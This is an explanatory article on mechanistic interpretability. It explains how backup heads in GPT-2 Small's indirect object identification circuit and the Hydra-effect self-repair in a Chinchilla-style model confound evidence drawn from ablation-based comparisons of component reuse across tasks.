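# Redundancy and self-repair as confounds for evidence from component reuse

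## What component reuse is taken to show, and how redundancy can mislead

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by how its internal parts work. In language models, the usual result is a circuit, which is a subset of the model's parts and the connections between them that researchers claim produces one particular behavior, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Each circuit covers a narrow task, so researchers attach weight to component reuse, which means the same part doing the same job on two or more tasks. Reuse seems to support the account of what that part does. Redundancy complicates this inference because, when several parts can do the same job, an experiment may identify one that does not normally do it. Two tasks can also look more or less alike inside the model than they are.

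### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. These scores are the logits, and a last step turns them into probabilities. On the way from input to logits the model keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text. This running list is the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update as

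z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention and m(l) is the output of its MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. A head gives a weight to each position up to the current one (it "attends" to the positions with high weights) and copies a transformed version of their contents to the current position. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions; an MLP layer works on each position separately. A component is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately, usually one attention head or one MLP layer.

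Layers add to the stream, so its final state and each logit are sums with one term per component, apart from a final rescaling step. This is why it makes sense to speak of a single head's contribution. The additive stream also makes substitution possible, because a later component takes the whole stream as input, including what earlier components added, and its output can change when one of those contributions is missing.

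### How researchers measure importance

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something else and seeing how the prediction changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with its output on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations. An average can also be a value that never occurs. For example, if the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, their average is the center. Activations from a real prompt tend to disturb the model less.

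They also let a researcher ask a more exact question. For example, the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" differ only in the landmark. A researcher can run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and overwrite one head's output with its value from the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run). This is called noising, and it tests whether the head's normal output is necessary to keep the answer "Rome". In denoising, the researcher instead puts the head's clean output into the corrupted run to test whether that alone is sufficient to restore "Rome". Both experiments detect only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. They would miss a component that registers that the answer must be a place, since both prompts call for one.

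Noising and denoising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. Suppose component C acts as an AND gate, producing the answer only if it receives signals from both A and B. Noising A breaks the behavior, but denoising A restores nothing because B is still corrupted. If C is instead an OR gate, which needs only one of the two signals, denoising A is enough to restore the behavior, but noising A does no damage because B still supplies a clean signal. Components that can stand in for each other behave like the inputs to an OR gate, so removing only one component at a time will tend to miss them.

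These experiments usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". Components that raise both logits equally don't affect it, and it is close to linear in the residual stream, so contributions roughly add up. One weakness is that the logit difference also rises when damage only lowers the wrong token's logit.

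Then there is the matter of what the rest of the network may do during the experiment. McGrath and colleagues borrow two definitions from the theory of causation. Let Y be the output of interest, for instance the logit difference, and let ã be the replacement value for component A:

total effect = Y(A set to ã) − Y(intact)

direct effect = Y(A set to ã, all other components held at their intact values) − Y(intact)

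The total effect of a change includes the responses of later components. To measure the direct effect, the researcher freezes those components at the values they had in the intact run. For example, suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head that normally adds nothing adds 2 whenever the earlier contribution is missing. Ablating the earlier head then has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of −1. A ranking by total effect would place that head below one that contributes 1.5 and has no substitute.

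Path patching applies the same idea to single connections. The researcher lets a changed activation reach only one chosen target, rather than spread through the whole network. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, use it to build circuits backwards. They find the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads that most affect those heads, and continue until they have explained the behavior. They patch only paths between attention heads and let the MLP layers recompute, so their definition of a direct effect is somewhat broader than the strict one and includes influence that travels through MLPs.

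### The argument from reuse

A common criticism of circuits is that each one explains only a single task. Merullo and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, a model handles every task in its own way, and having a circuit for each task leaves researchers no better off than having the full model. Component reuse would help because a small set of general components might then explain a wide range of behavior.

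1. On one task, the researcher patches or ablates components and ranks them by their effect on the logit difference.
2. The researcher gives a high-ranking head a role, meaning the job it does in the circuit. The evidence is which tokens the head attends to and which tokens its output makes more likely. A head that attends to a name and raises the logit of that name gets the role of copying names to the output.
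3. On another task, the researcher repeats the ranking and finds the same head near the top.
4. The researcher concludes that the head does the same job on both tasks, and that the role describes the head itself and is no accident of the prompts used to find it.

This argument has some merit. A role worked out on one set of prompts may fit only those prompts, so a second task is a fair test of it. The argument is stronger if the researcher repeats step 2 on the new task rather than going straight from the ranking to the conclusion. Merullo and colleagues do this for the copying heads behind the overlap they report between two tasks. But inferring "does the same job on both tasks" from "important on both tasks" still relies on two assumptions that researchers seldom state.

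One assumption is that importance scores track what a component does in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues call a drop in performance after ablation a reasonable definition of importance, but the drop reflects the component's role only if nothing compensates for its removal. Without compensation, one would even expect ablation to overstate a component's contribution, since removing it should also disrupt everything downstream. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the difficulty to the idea of cause behind ablation, on which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. It uses a stock example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would shatter it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so by the ablation test neither rock broke it.

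In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have hit it a moment later. Stopping Suzy's rock wouldn't save the bottle, because Billy's would break it instead. Mueller counts backup heads as preemption. These are heads in a language model that contribute more when researchers remove the head that normally does the job. He is more cautious about overdetermination. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model, and that parallel contributions in a network often add up, in which case researchers can still measure each one. But overdetermination is hard to rule out, because an investigator would have to ablate components in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with every component added.

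The other assumption is that jobs and components match one to one. This is often true of machines because people design them that way. Whitacre (2009), in *Degeneracy*, observes that planners give each part a single function and remove overlaps from the outset, partly to keep cause and effect easy to follow, and then add spare parts where they want safety. Biological systems have no such allocation, so several parts may contribute to one function, and one part may contribute to several functions depending on its surroundings. Training a language model does not allocate jobs to heads in advance either. Experiments are needed to find out whether heads still end up with one job each, and an argument that assumes they do cannot be evidence for it.

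### Redundancy and degeneracy

Redundancy generally means that several components can do the same job. In the strict sense, it means identical parts with identical functions, like the engines of a twin-engine boat. Biologists call the looser case degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define as "the ability of elements that are structurally different to perform the same function" or to yield the same output. They argue that it occurs throughout biology, from genes to populations. For instance, cells can break down glucose by two different chemical pathways. Whitacre notes that each pathway can replace the other if necessary, although their overall effects on metabolism differ.

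Strict redundancy and degeneracy support different predictions. Strictly redundant parts are interchangeable under all conditions, so a result about one holds for the other. Degenerate parts are interchangeable only under some conditions, and a result obtained under those conditions may fail elsewhere. An observer cannot distinguish redundancy from degeneracy by studying a single set of conditions. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) apply this point to research on movement, where even a thorough count of the solutions that produce a behavior shows only that there are many. To establish degeneracy, one has to move the system away from the conditions under which the solutions looked equivalent and see whether they remain equivalent.

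In crabs, for example, a small cluster of nerve cells drives the chewing rhythm of the gastric mill, a set of teeth in the stomach. Experimenters can start the rhythm by stimulating the neuron MCN1 or by bathing the cluster in the peptide CabPK. The two methods set up circuits with different cellular and synaptic mechanisms, but the rhythms are much alike. In 2021 Powell et al. disturbed both circuits in two ways. The hormone CCAP made the two rhythms less alike, even though it activated the same ionic current in the same neuron in both circuits. The sensory neuron GPR acted through different synapses in each circuit but produced comparable responses.

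The hormone acted on a shared part in the same way but had different effects because the rest of the circuit was different, so a shared part does not guarantee a shared function. The sensory neuron had similar effects by different routes, so a matching response did not show a matching mechanism, and an investigator who had tested only GPR would have had no reason to suspect two circuits.

This vocabulary needs care when applied to language models. Paclet and Duprat warn that hardly any two elements in living tissue are structurally identical, so almost everything would count as degenerate under a purely structural test. The same holds for attention heads, since no two heads in a trained model have the same weights. It is more useful to ask whether their effects differ on some prompt, and the answer depends on which output the researcher measures. Two heads may raise the logit difference between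 "Rome" and "Paris" by the same amount but affect other tokens quite differently.

### Missed reuse and overclaimed reuse

Missed reuse is the error of concluding that two tasks have little in common inside the model when the same job recurs in both. This can happen when different heads do the job on each task. No component is then strictly reused, but a head-by-head comparison also won't show that the procedure is the same. It can also happen when one head does the job on both tasks but other heads compensate for its loss on one of them, so that its score there falls below the cutoff for the circuit. The second case resembles an example of degeneracy that *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, gives: a boat that either sails or oars can propel. Suppose such a boat sails on two regular crossings but carries rowers on only one. Lowering the sails stops it on the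 crossing without rowers and barely delays it on the other. An inspector who relied on this test would report that the sails matter on only one crossing, although they normally move the boat on both.

Overclaimed reuse is the error of concluding that a head does the same job on two tasks when it does not. The head may be able to do the job on the second task but do it only when the experiment disables the head that normally does. It may also be active and important on both tasks but do different work on each. An importance score cannot reveal this difference because it measures the size of a change in the output, not the operation that produced it. The first case is common in offices. *Networked buffering*, an article on how complex systems withstand disturbance, mentions people whose job descriptions overlap. Suppose an accountant prepares the invoices and also knows how to run the payroll.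 A consultant who studies the office while the payroll clerk is on leave will see the accountant paying the staff, and may well record payroll as one of her regular duties.

These errors push the count of shared heads in opposite directions, but we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. A comparison of two circuits can miss a head that both tasks use and also count as shared a head that does unrelated work on each. So without further experiments, the percentage of heads that two circuits share is neither a lower nor an upper bound on how much of the mechanism they share.

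## Backup heads in GPT-2 Small's indirect object identification circuit

The best-known backup heads are in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit this model uses to choose between two names at the end of a sentence. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), researchers use this circuit more than any other to test methods that locate a behavior inside a model. It is also one of the few circuits whose discoverers knocked out heads in groups as well as one at a time, which is how they found the backup heads.

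### The task

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so the task of predicting her name is called indirect object identification (IOI). One simple way to solve it is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, with names, places and objects chosen at random. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference ("Mary" minus "John" in the example) was 3.56, and the model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%.

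*Interpretability in the Wild* knocked out heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that used the same template but three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in such a prompt, so it has no single right answer. The average keeps what these prompts share, such as the fact that a head outputs some name, but loses the information about which name it should be.

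### The classes of heads

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a technique they introduced for this study. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Number | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Previous token | 2 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Induction | 4 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
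| S-inhibition | 4 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 3 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

**Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John" and attend back to the first. Their output carries the position of the first "John" and so also signals that the name has occurred before.

**Induction heads** supply the same information in a different way. They usually continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and A appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. It relies on **previous token heads**, which record at each position what the token before it was. In the example, the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went", the word that followed the first one. Later heads use the output as a pointer to the first "John", not as a prediction of "went", which would be useless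 here. Two of the four induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, also pass the standard induction test on repeated strings of random tokens. A researcher who compared IOI with a text-repetition task would find these heads active in both, with much the same attention pattern, even though their output is used differently in each.

**S-inhibition heads** (S stands for subject) act at the final word, "to". They attend to the second "John" and pass on information that steers the name movers away from that name. The information has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts that altered one or both, and found that a simple sum described the results well:

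logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The position signal affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

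**Name mover heads** also act at "to". They attend to "Mary", with an average attention probability of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

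**Negative name mover heads** also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, a behavior later researchers called copy suppression. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging protects the model from confident mistakes.

The circuit contains no MLP layers, although the task depends on them. Knocking out every MLP after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

### How the backups came to light

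Since every class had several heads, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had overlooked any name movers by knocking out the three known ones together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the model should have lost most of its ability to produce the right name if those three heads did all the copying.

They then knocked out the name movers, repeated the path patching from each head to the logits, and compared the results with the first round. Heads that had made a small positive contribution now made the largest ones. The negative name movers' effect became less negative, and 10.7 began to favor the correct name. The behavior survived partly because some heads favored "Mary" more strongly and partly because others worked against it less.

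The backup class consists of the heads that belonged to no other class and had a direct effect above 2% after the knockout. Wang and colleagues describe this choice as arbitrary. The rule depends only on the size of a head's effect after the knockout, so a head with the same modest effect before and after can qualify as a backup.

The eight heads behave differently in the intact model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, and 11.2 favors "John", the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John"; the paper's main text describes it as copying that name, while an appendix describes it as writing negatively. Redundancy in the strict sense means having spare copies of a single part, so "degeneracy" is a better word for these heads.

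The backup heads also appear to contribute to tasks other than IOI. On repeated strings of random tokens, most of the name movers and backups raised the logit of the next token. A head that serves mainly as a backup on IOI may therefore contribute regularly on another task.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, caused the backup heads to form, but they did not test this.

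### Faithfulness and completeness

The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness. Wang and colleagues knocked out everything outside their 26 heads and found that the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. They also tried a simpler circuit without backups or negative name movers, which by their description has 13 heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, so there was no reason to include the backups based on faithfulness alone.

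The difficulty is that of the OR gate again: a researcher who finds one of two interchangeable circuits can reproduce the behavior and miss the other. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit to keep matching the model when both lose the same heads. For any set K of heads in the circuit,

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

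where F is the average logit difference. Suppose K is the three name movers. The full model hardly suffers from losing them because it has backups, whereas a circuit that omits the backups suffers badly, and the difference between the two reveals the omission.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. They tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. On the random sets and whole classes, the 26-head circuit did well and the 13-head circuit did clearly worse. But the greedy search found sets for which the 26-head circuit had a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The 13-head circuit did about equally badly under this search. One of the sets it found combined two name movers, two induction heads and a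 previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not say what these sets had in common.

Knocking out whole classes of heads exposed the missing backups, but this requires a researcher to know which heads belong together. The greedy search did not require this knowledge, and its results imply that parts of the model outside the 26 heads also matter once certain heads in the circuit are knocked out.

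A third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to make a difference after some other set of heads is removed. All 26 heads passed, but some only narrowly. To show an effect for backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, Wang and colleagues first had to knock out other name-moving heads and the negative ones. Removing either backup then lowered the circuit's logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

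### The same heads measured again

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout in *Conditional Co-Ablation* while testing a method for finding backups. They used a single template, replaced the heads' outputs with zero, and calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

| | Intact model | Without the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 |
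| Eight backups | 0.567 | 1.680 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 |
| Logit difference | 2.574 | 2.290 |

The contributions of the three groups do not add up to the logit difference because other parts of the model, such as the MLP layers, also contribute. The loss is about 11%, roughly double the original figure, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because the prompts and the type of ablation differ. In both studies, the model still does the task nearly as well after losing its three largest contributors.

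The backups' contribution almost triples, rising by 1.11, but this is only about half of the compensation. The contribution of the other 133 heads rises by 1.17. These include the negative name movers, which probably account for part of the rise, since Wang and colleagues saw them weaken. An investigator who looked only for heads that take over copying the name would miss the half that comes from these other heads.

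Some of the increase could also come from the model's rescaling of the residual stream, because removing large contributions changes the scale of everything that remains. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors at their values from the intact model, the backups' ablation effect still grew by about 80% as much, so rescaling explains only a small part of the increase.

The first column shows that the backups already contribute 0.567 in the intact model, about 22% of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues wrote that these heads copy names only when the regular name movers are ablated, which is too strong, although their own appendix mentions small positive contributions before ablation. On average, a backup contributes about 0.07 and a name mover about 0.84. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers one at a time and measured the additional damage from ablating a backup.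 The average rose from 0.046 with all name movers present to 0.059, 0.083 and finally 0.102. These figures suggest that the backups' share grows gradually as name movers are removed, rather than being switched on.

Gong and colleagues also compared separate and joint ablation:

| Heads ablated | Separate effects added up | Effect of joint ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
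| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For random sets of the same size, the joint damage was about equal to the sum. In the first row, the name movers directly contribute 2.5 to the logit difference, but removing one lowers the difference by only about 0.1 on average. Ranking heads by separate ablation on two tasks could therefore miss reuse.

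### Which heads count as backups

Removing all eleven heads still leaves about half of the original logit difference (1.27 of 2.57), so the list of backups is probably too short. Gong and colleagues made another list without removing any name movers. They looked for heads that attend to the indirect object and are built to copy names, yet contribute little in the intact model. Of the five heads they found, three were already on the original list, and 11.1 and 11.6 were new. When they then removed the name movers, the direct contribution of these five heads grew more than that of comparable heads.

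The original list may also include heads that do not belong there. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of individual backups with the name movers present and again with them ablated. They call the difference an interaction effect. It was at most 0.02 for 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, so these heads had about the same effect either way. They are three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, and on this evidence they are better described as weak name movers that are always active. The effect of 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and those of 10.6 and 11.9 grew by smaller amounts. The effect of 11.2 went from −0.36 to 0.24, so this head hurts performance on the task in the intact model and helps once the name movers are ablated.

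The architecture supports the same conclusion for 9.0. Two of the name movers are in layer 9 and the third is in layer 10. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and no head receives input from later layers, so knocking out the name movers cannot change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. If either head's measured effect changes after the knockout, the cause must be later in the model, such as in the final rescaling.

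Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects, however, while Wang and colleagues chose the backups by direct effect. A head's direct effect can grow without any change in its total effect if later heads offset the growth, so the findings do not strictly contradict each other, but they would lead to different lists of backup heads. Published counts of the heads in the whole circuit also differ. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference website lists the number as 28 and does not explain the difference.

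### What the backups do to an overlap figure

Suppose a researcher checks which of the IOI circuit's 26 heads also appear in the circuit for a second task, and finds 15 of the 18 heads that are not backups but none of the eight backups.

- Without backups in the list, the overlap is 15 of 18, or 83%.
- With backups in the list, it is 15 of 26, or 58%.

The model and the experiments are the same in both cases. Most readers would take 83% as a sign that the two tasks share a mechanism, and many would take 58% as a sign that they share only part of one.

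An uneven search could easily produce the lower figure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that knocking out groups of heads is no longer standard practice because it does not scale. If the researcher builds the second circuit by testing heads one at a time in the intact model, backups are unlikely to appear in it, and all eight count against the overlap even if they would respond the same way on the second task. If the researcher then knocks out the name movers on the second task as well and finds the same eight backups, the overlap rises to 23 of 26, or 88%.

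But 88% can't simply be treated as the correct answer that a better search would find, because a knockout shows what a head does in a damaged model. Counting a head as shared on that evidence alone would overclaim reuse. On IOI, the backup heads as a group also contribute in the intact model, so excluding them all would also be wrong.

Reclassifying a few heads changes the overlap. If researchers treat 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 as ordinary name movers, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do, the list without backups has 21 heads instead of 18. The overlap is then 71% if the second circuit contains none of the three and 86% if it contains all of them. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state whether they looked for backups the same way on both tasks, what threshold they used and whether they counted the backups they found.

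## The Hydra effect in factual recall

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported compensation similar to that of GPT-2 Small's backup heads in a model more than fifty times as large, on prompts that call for facts. This suggests that such compensation is not peculiar to one small model and one artificial task. The team had set out to automate ablation studies and noticed that the network's computations changed as they ablated more of it. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads in place of those it loses. They admit the name is loose, because the model usually recovers only part of what it lost.

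### The model and the prompts

The model follows the design of Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind language model, and has about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation but leaves out the answer. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball".

McGrath and colleagues took their prompts from Counterfact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built to test methods for changing single facts in a model. It was introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, though McGrath and colleagues credit it to the paper on indirect object identification. The 2022 paper's experiments on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, suggest that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant fact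 to the end of the prompt. McGrath and colleagues intervened only at the end of the prompt, so their attention ablations disrupt the copying but leave the recall at the subject's name intact.

*The Hydra Effect* used 1,209 prompts, although Counterfact has 21,919 records. Meng and colleagues released a smaller file of facts with the same paper as Counterfact, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) counts 1,209 records in that file. If the prompts came from it, they are probably easy, because Meng and colleagues say they selected known facts by checking that GPT-2 XL could complete them. A 7-billion-parameter model may have more ways to reach an easy answer than a hard one, so the amount of compensation might not carry over to obscure facts.

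### Two measures of a layer's importance

McGrath and colleagues measured importance by the logit of the model's top choice minus the average logit of all tokens. Unlike the logit difference, this measure gives a high score to a layer that raises "baseball" and "football" equally.

The first measure is based on unembedding, the step that turns the residual stream into logits. Instead of applying it to the whole stream, the researcher applies it to the output of one layer:

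Δ_unembed(l) = [a(l) G W / σ]ᵢ

where a(l) is the output of attention layer l at the last position, W is the matrix that converts the stream to logits, G is a set of learned scaling factors, and i is the model's top choice. The number σ measures the size of the final residual stream, and the researcher keeps it at its value from the intact run. The formula leaves out the subtraction of the average logit. With σ fixed, Δ_unembed is approximately the layer's direct effect with the sign reversed.

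The second measure is the total effect on the logit of i of replacing a(l) with another value, ã(l). A helpful layer scores positive on the first measure and negative on the second, so we compare the sizes of the scores and ignore their signs.

For ã(l), McGrath and colleagues used the layer's output on each of 15 other prompts and averaged the 15 effects. This resample ablation differs from mean ablation, which averages the activations first and then runs the model once. On average, the replacements brought the ablated layer's direct contribution close to zero, but single replacements varied widely. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the experimenter does not control how much signal resample ablation removes, because the amount depends on the replacement prompt. For instance, replacing a layer's output on the Wagner prompt with its output on a prompt about another baseball player could leave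 much of the support for "baseball" in place.

McGrath and colleagues expected ablation to show at least as large an effect as unembedding, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers after it. But the unembedding measure was larger for most prompts and layers. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers, where few layers remain downstream to respond to the ablation.

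### Self-repair and erasure

If σ stays fixed, the change in the logit after an ablation is the loss of the layer's own contribution plus any change in the contributions of later layers. McGrath and colleagues call the second part the compensatory effect:

compensatory effect = sum over later attention and MLP layers of (contribution after ablation − contribution before)

They use two toy models to show how this sum could cancel the loss completely. In self-repair, a later component contributes nothing while the earlier one works, and supplies the missing amount when the earlier one fails. In erasure, a later component always subtracts what the earlier one added, so removing the earlier one also removes the subtraction. The table adapts both models to a layer that adds 2 to the logit, with 70% compensation.

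| | Self-repair | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Layer's own contribution, intact | 2 | 2 |
| Later layers, intact | 0 | −1.4 |
| Combined contribution, intact | 2 | 0.6 |
| Later layers, after ablation | 1.4 | 0 |
| Combined contribution, after ablation | 1.4 | 0 |
| Loss from ablation | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both measures are the same in the two columns, although the intact models differ. Under self-repair, the layer supplies 2 units of the output, and ablation understates its contribution. Under erasure, only 0.6 of what the layer adds survives, so ablation gives the better estimate of its net contribution and unembedding overstates it. A researcher therefore can't always prefer one measure. The columns differ in the later layers, so the researcher has to examine each of those layers before and after the ablation.

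### Layer 18 and layer 20

McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct contribution in an intact run, then ablated one layer and recorded the contributions again. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, which normally supports the model's answer strongly. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less after the ablation. The example therefore combines self-repair in the attention layers with reduced erasure in the MLPs.

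An increase in layer 20's contribution shows that it gives more support to the same token, but not that it now performs layer 18's function. Layer 18 may also have supplied information that later layers use for other purposes, and McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether layer 20 replaced that too. They suggest ablating several layers together to find out. They call these first examples largely anecdotal because they picked layers with large direct contributions.

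### Results over all prompts

They then ablated every attention and MLP layer in turn on all 1,209 prompts. For each layer, they fitted a straight line relating its direct effect to the compensation. The slope estimates how much of the loss the later layers restore, and the share of variance explained indicates how consistently compensation follows direct effect across prompts.

The relation was strong only in the intermediate layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act mainly through later layers. The last layers had little effect beyond their direct one. The relation was closest at attention layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the damage was repaired.

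The slope was below one at every attention layer after layer 13, so compensation was incomplete. It was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where McGrath and colleagues estimate that later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The measured effect of ablating one of these middle layers would therefore be less than a third of its direct contribution.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. After ablations of earlier layers, much of the response came from changes in other attention layers. By layer 22, the MLP response was the better predictor. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that reduced their opposition. The paper attributes the 92% at layer 23 to the Hydra effect, but this response was mostly reduced erasure, and hardly any of it was one attention layer taking over from another.

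### Compensation without dropout

Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, since it disables random parts of a network during training and so could favor the development of substitutes. But DeepMind trained the Chinchilla-style model without dropout or the related techniques that skip whole layers, and the model still compensated, so compensation does not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved the earlier hypothesis. That is right if it was meant as a general explanation, but dropout could still have encouraged the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

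They conjecture that if training updates sometimes damage a component by accident, a network that tolerates such damage would have an advantage even without dropout. They did not test this.

Later evidence suggests that dropout might discourage one form of opposition between layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers during ordinary runs, without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the dropout in their designs may be the reason. The evidence for that explanation is weak because the seven families differ in many other ways. The pattern also concerns adjacent layers, whereas layer 20 responded to the loss of layer 18.

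### Whether two tasks share a layer

McGrath and colleagues pooled all their prompts and did not compare tasks, but their results have a direct bearing on such comparisons. Suppose a layer contributes 2 to the logit on each of two tasks, and a researcher counts a layer as important if its effect is at least 1. If later layers restore 70% of the loss on one task and nothing on the other, then:

| | Task with compensation | Task without compensation | Shared? |
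|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Ablation | 0.6 | 2 | No |

If the compensation is self-repair, the ablation fails to detect reuse, because the layer supplies the same support on both tasks. If it is reduced erasure, whether the layer does the same job on both tasks depends on how the researcher defines a job. The layer adds the same thing to the residual stream on both tasks, but on one of them later layers cancel most of it before it reaches the output.

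Ablation and unembedding can also disagree in the opposite direction for early layers. Ablating these layers may affect both tasks even though they have no direct effect on the logits in either, so a comparison based on unembedding would leave them out.

The slope of compensation differs between layers, and nothing in the study suggests that it would be equal across tasks. If compensation restored 70% everywhere, researchers could correct for it, and the ranking of layers would stay the same.

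Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, argue that self-repair is less of a concern for finding circuits, because researchers only need to know which components are important, not exactly how important they are. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they would stay above the cutoff even if self-repair hid much of their effect. Rushing and Nanda accept that components near the cutoff may still be misclassified. These errors matter more when comparing two tasks than when studying one, because misclassifying a component on either task changes the overlap, and a few errors make a large difference when a circuit has only a couple of dozen components.

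### How far the result extends

The study treats all the heads in an attention layer as one unit. Layer 20's increase could come from one head or several, and different heads could produce it on different prompts. Two tasks could therefore share layer 20 without sharing any of the heads that matter. Claiming reuse would then be an overclaim at the level of heads, which is the level researchers usually care about. McGrath and colleagues describe studying individual heads as the natural next step.

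Rushing and Nanda found that direct effects and ablation results were poorly correlated for many single heads, not only for whole layers. The poor agreement therefore doesn't arise just because ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, as they had thought it might.

Another possibility is that later layers react to any large disturbance, whatever information it removes. *The Hydra Effect* has no control for this. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes one for a vision model, comparing the ablation with a disturbance of the same size and position that is unrelated to what the ablated block computed. In that model, compensation depended on the block's content and not just on the size of the disturbance. The same control would be worth running on a language model.

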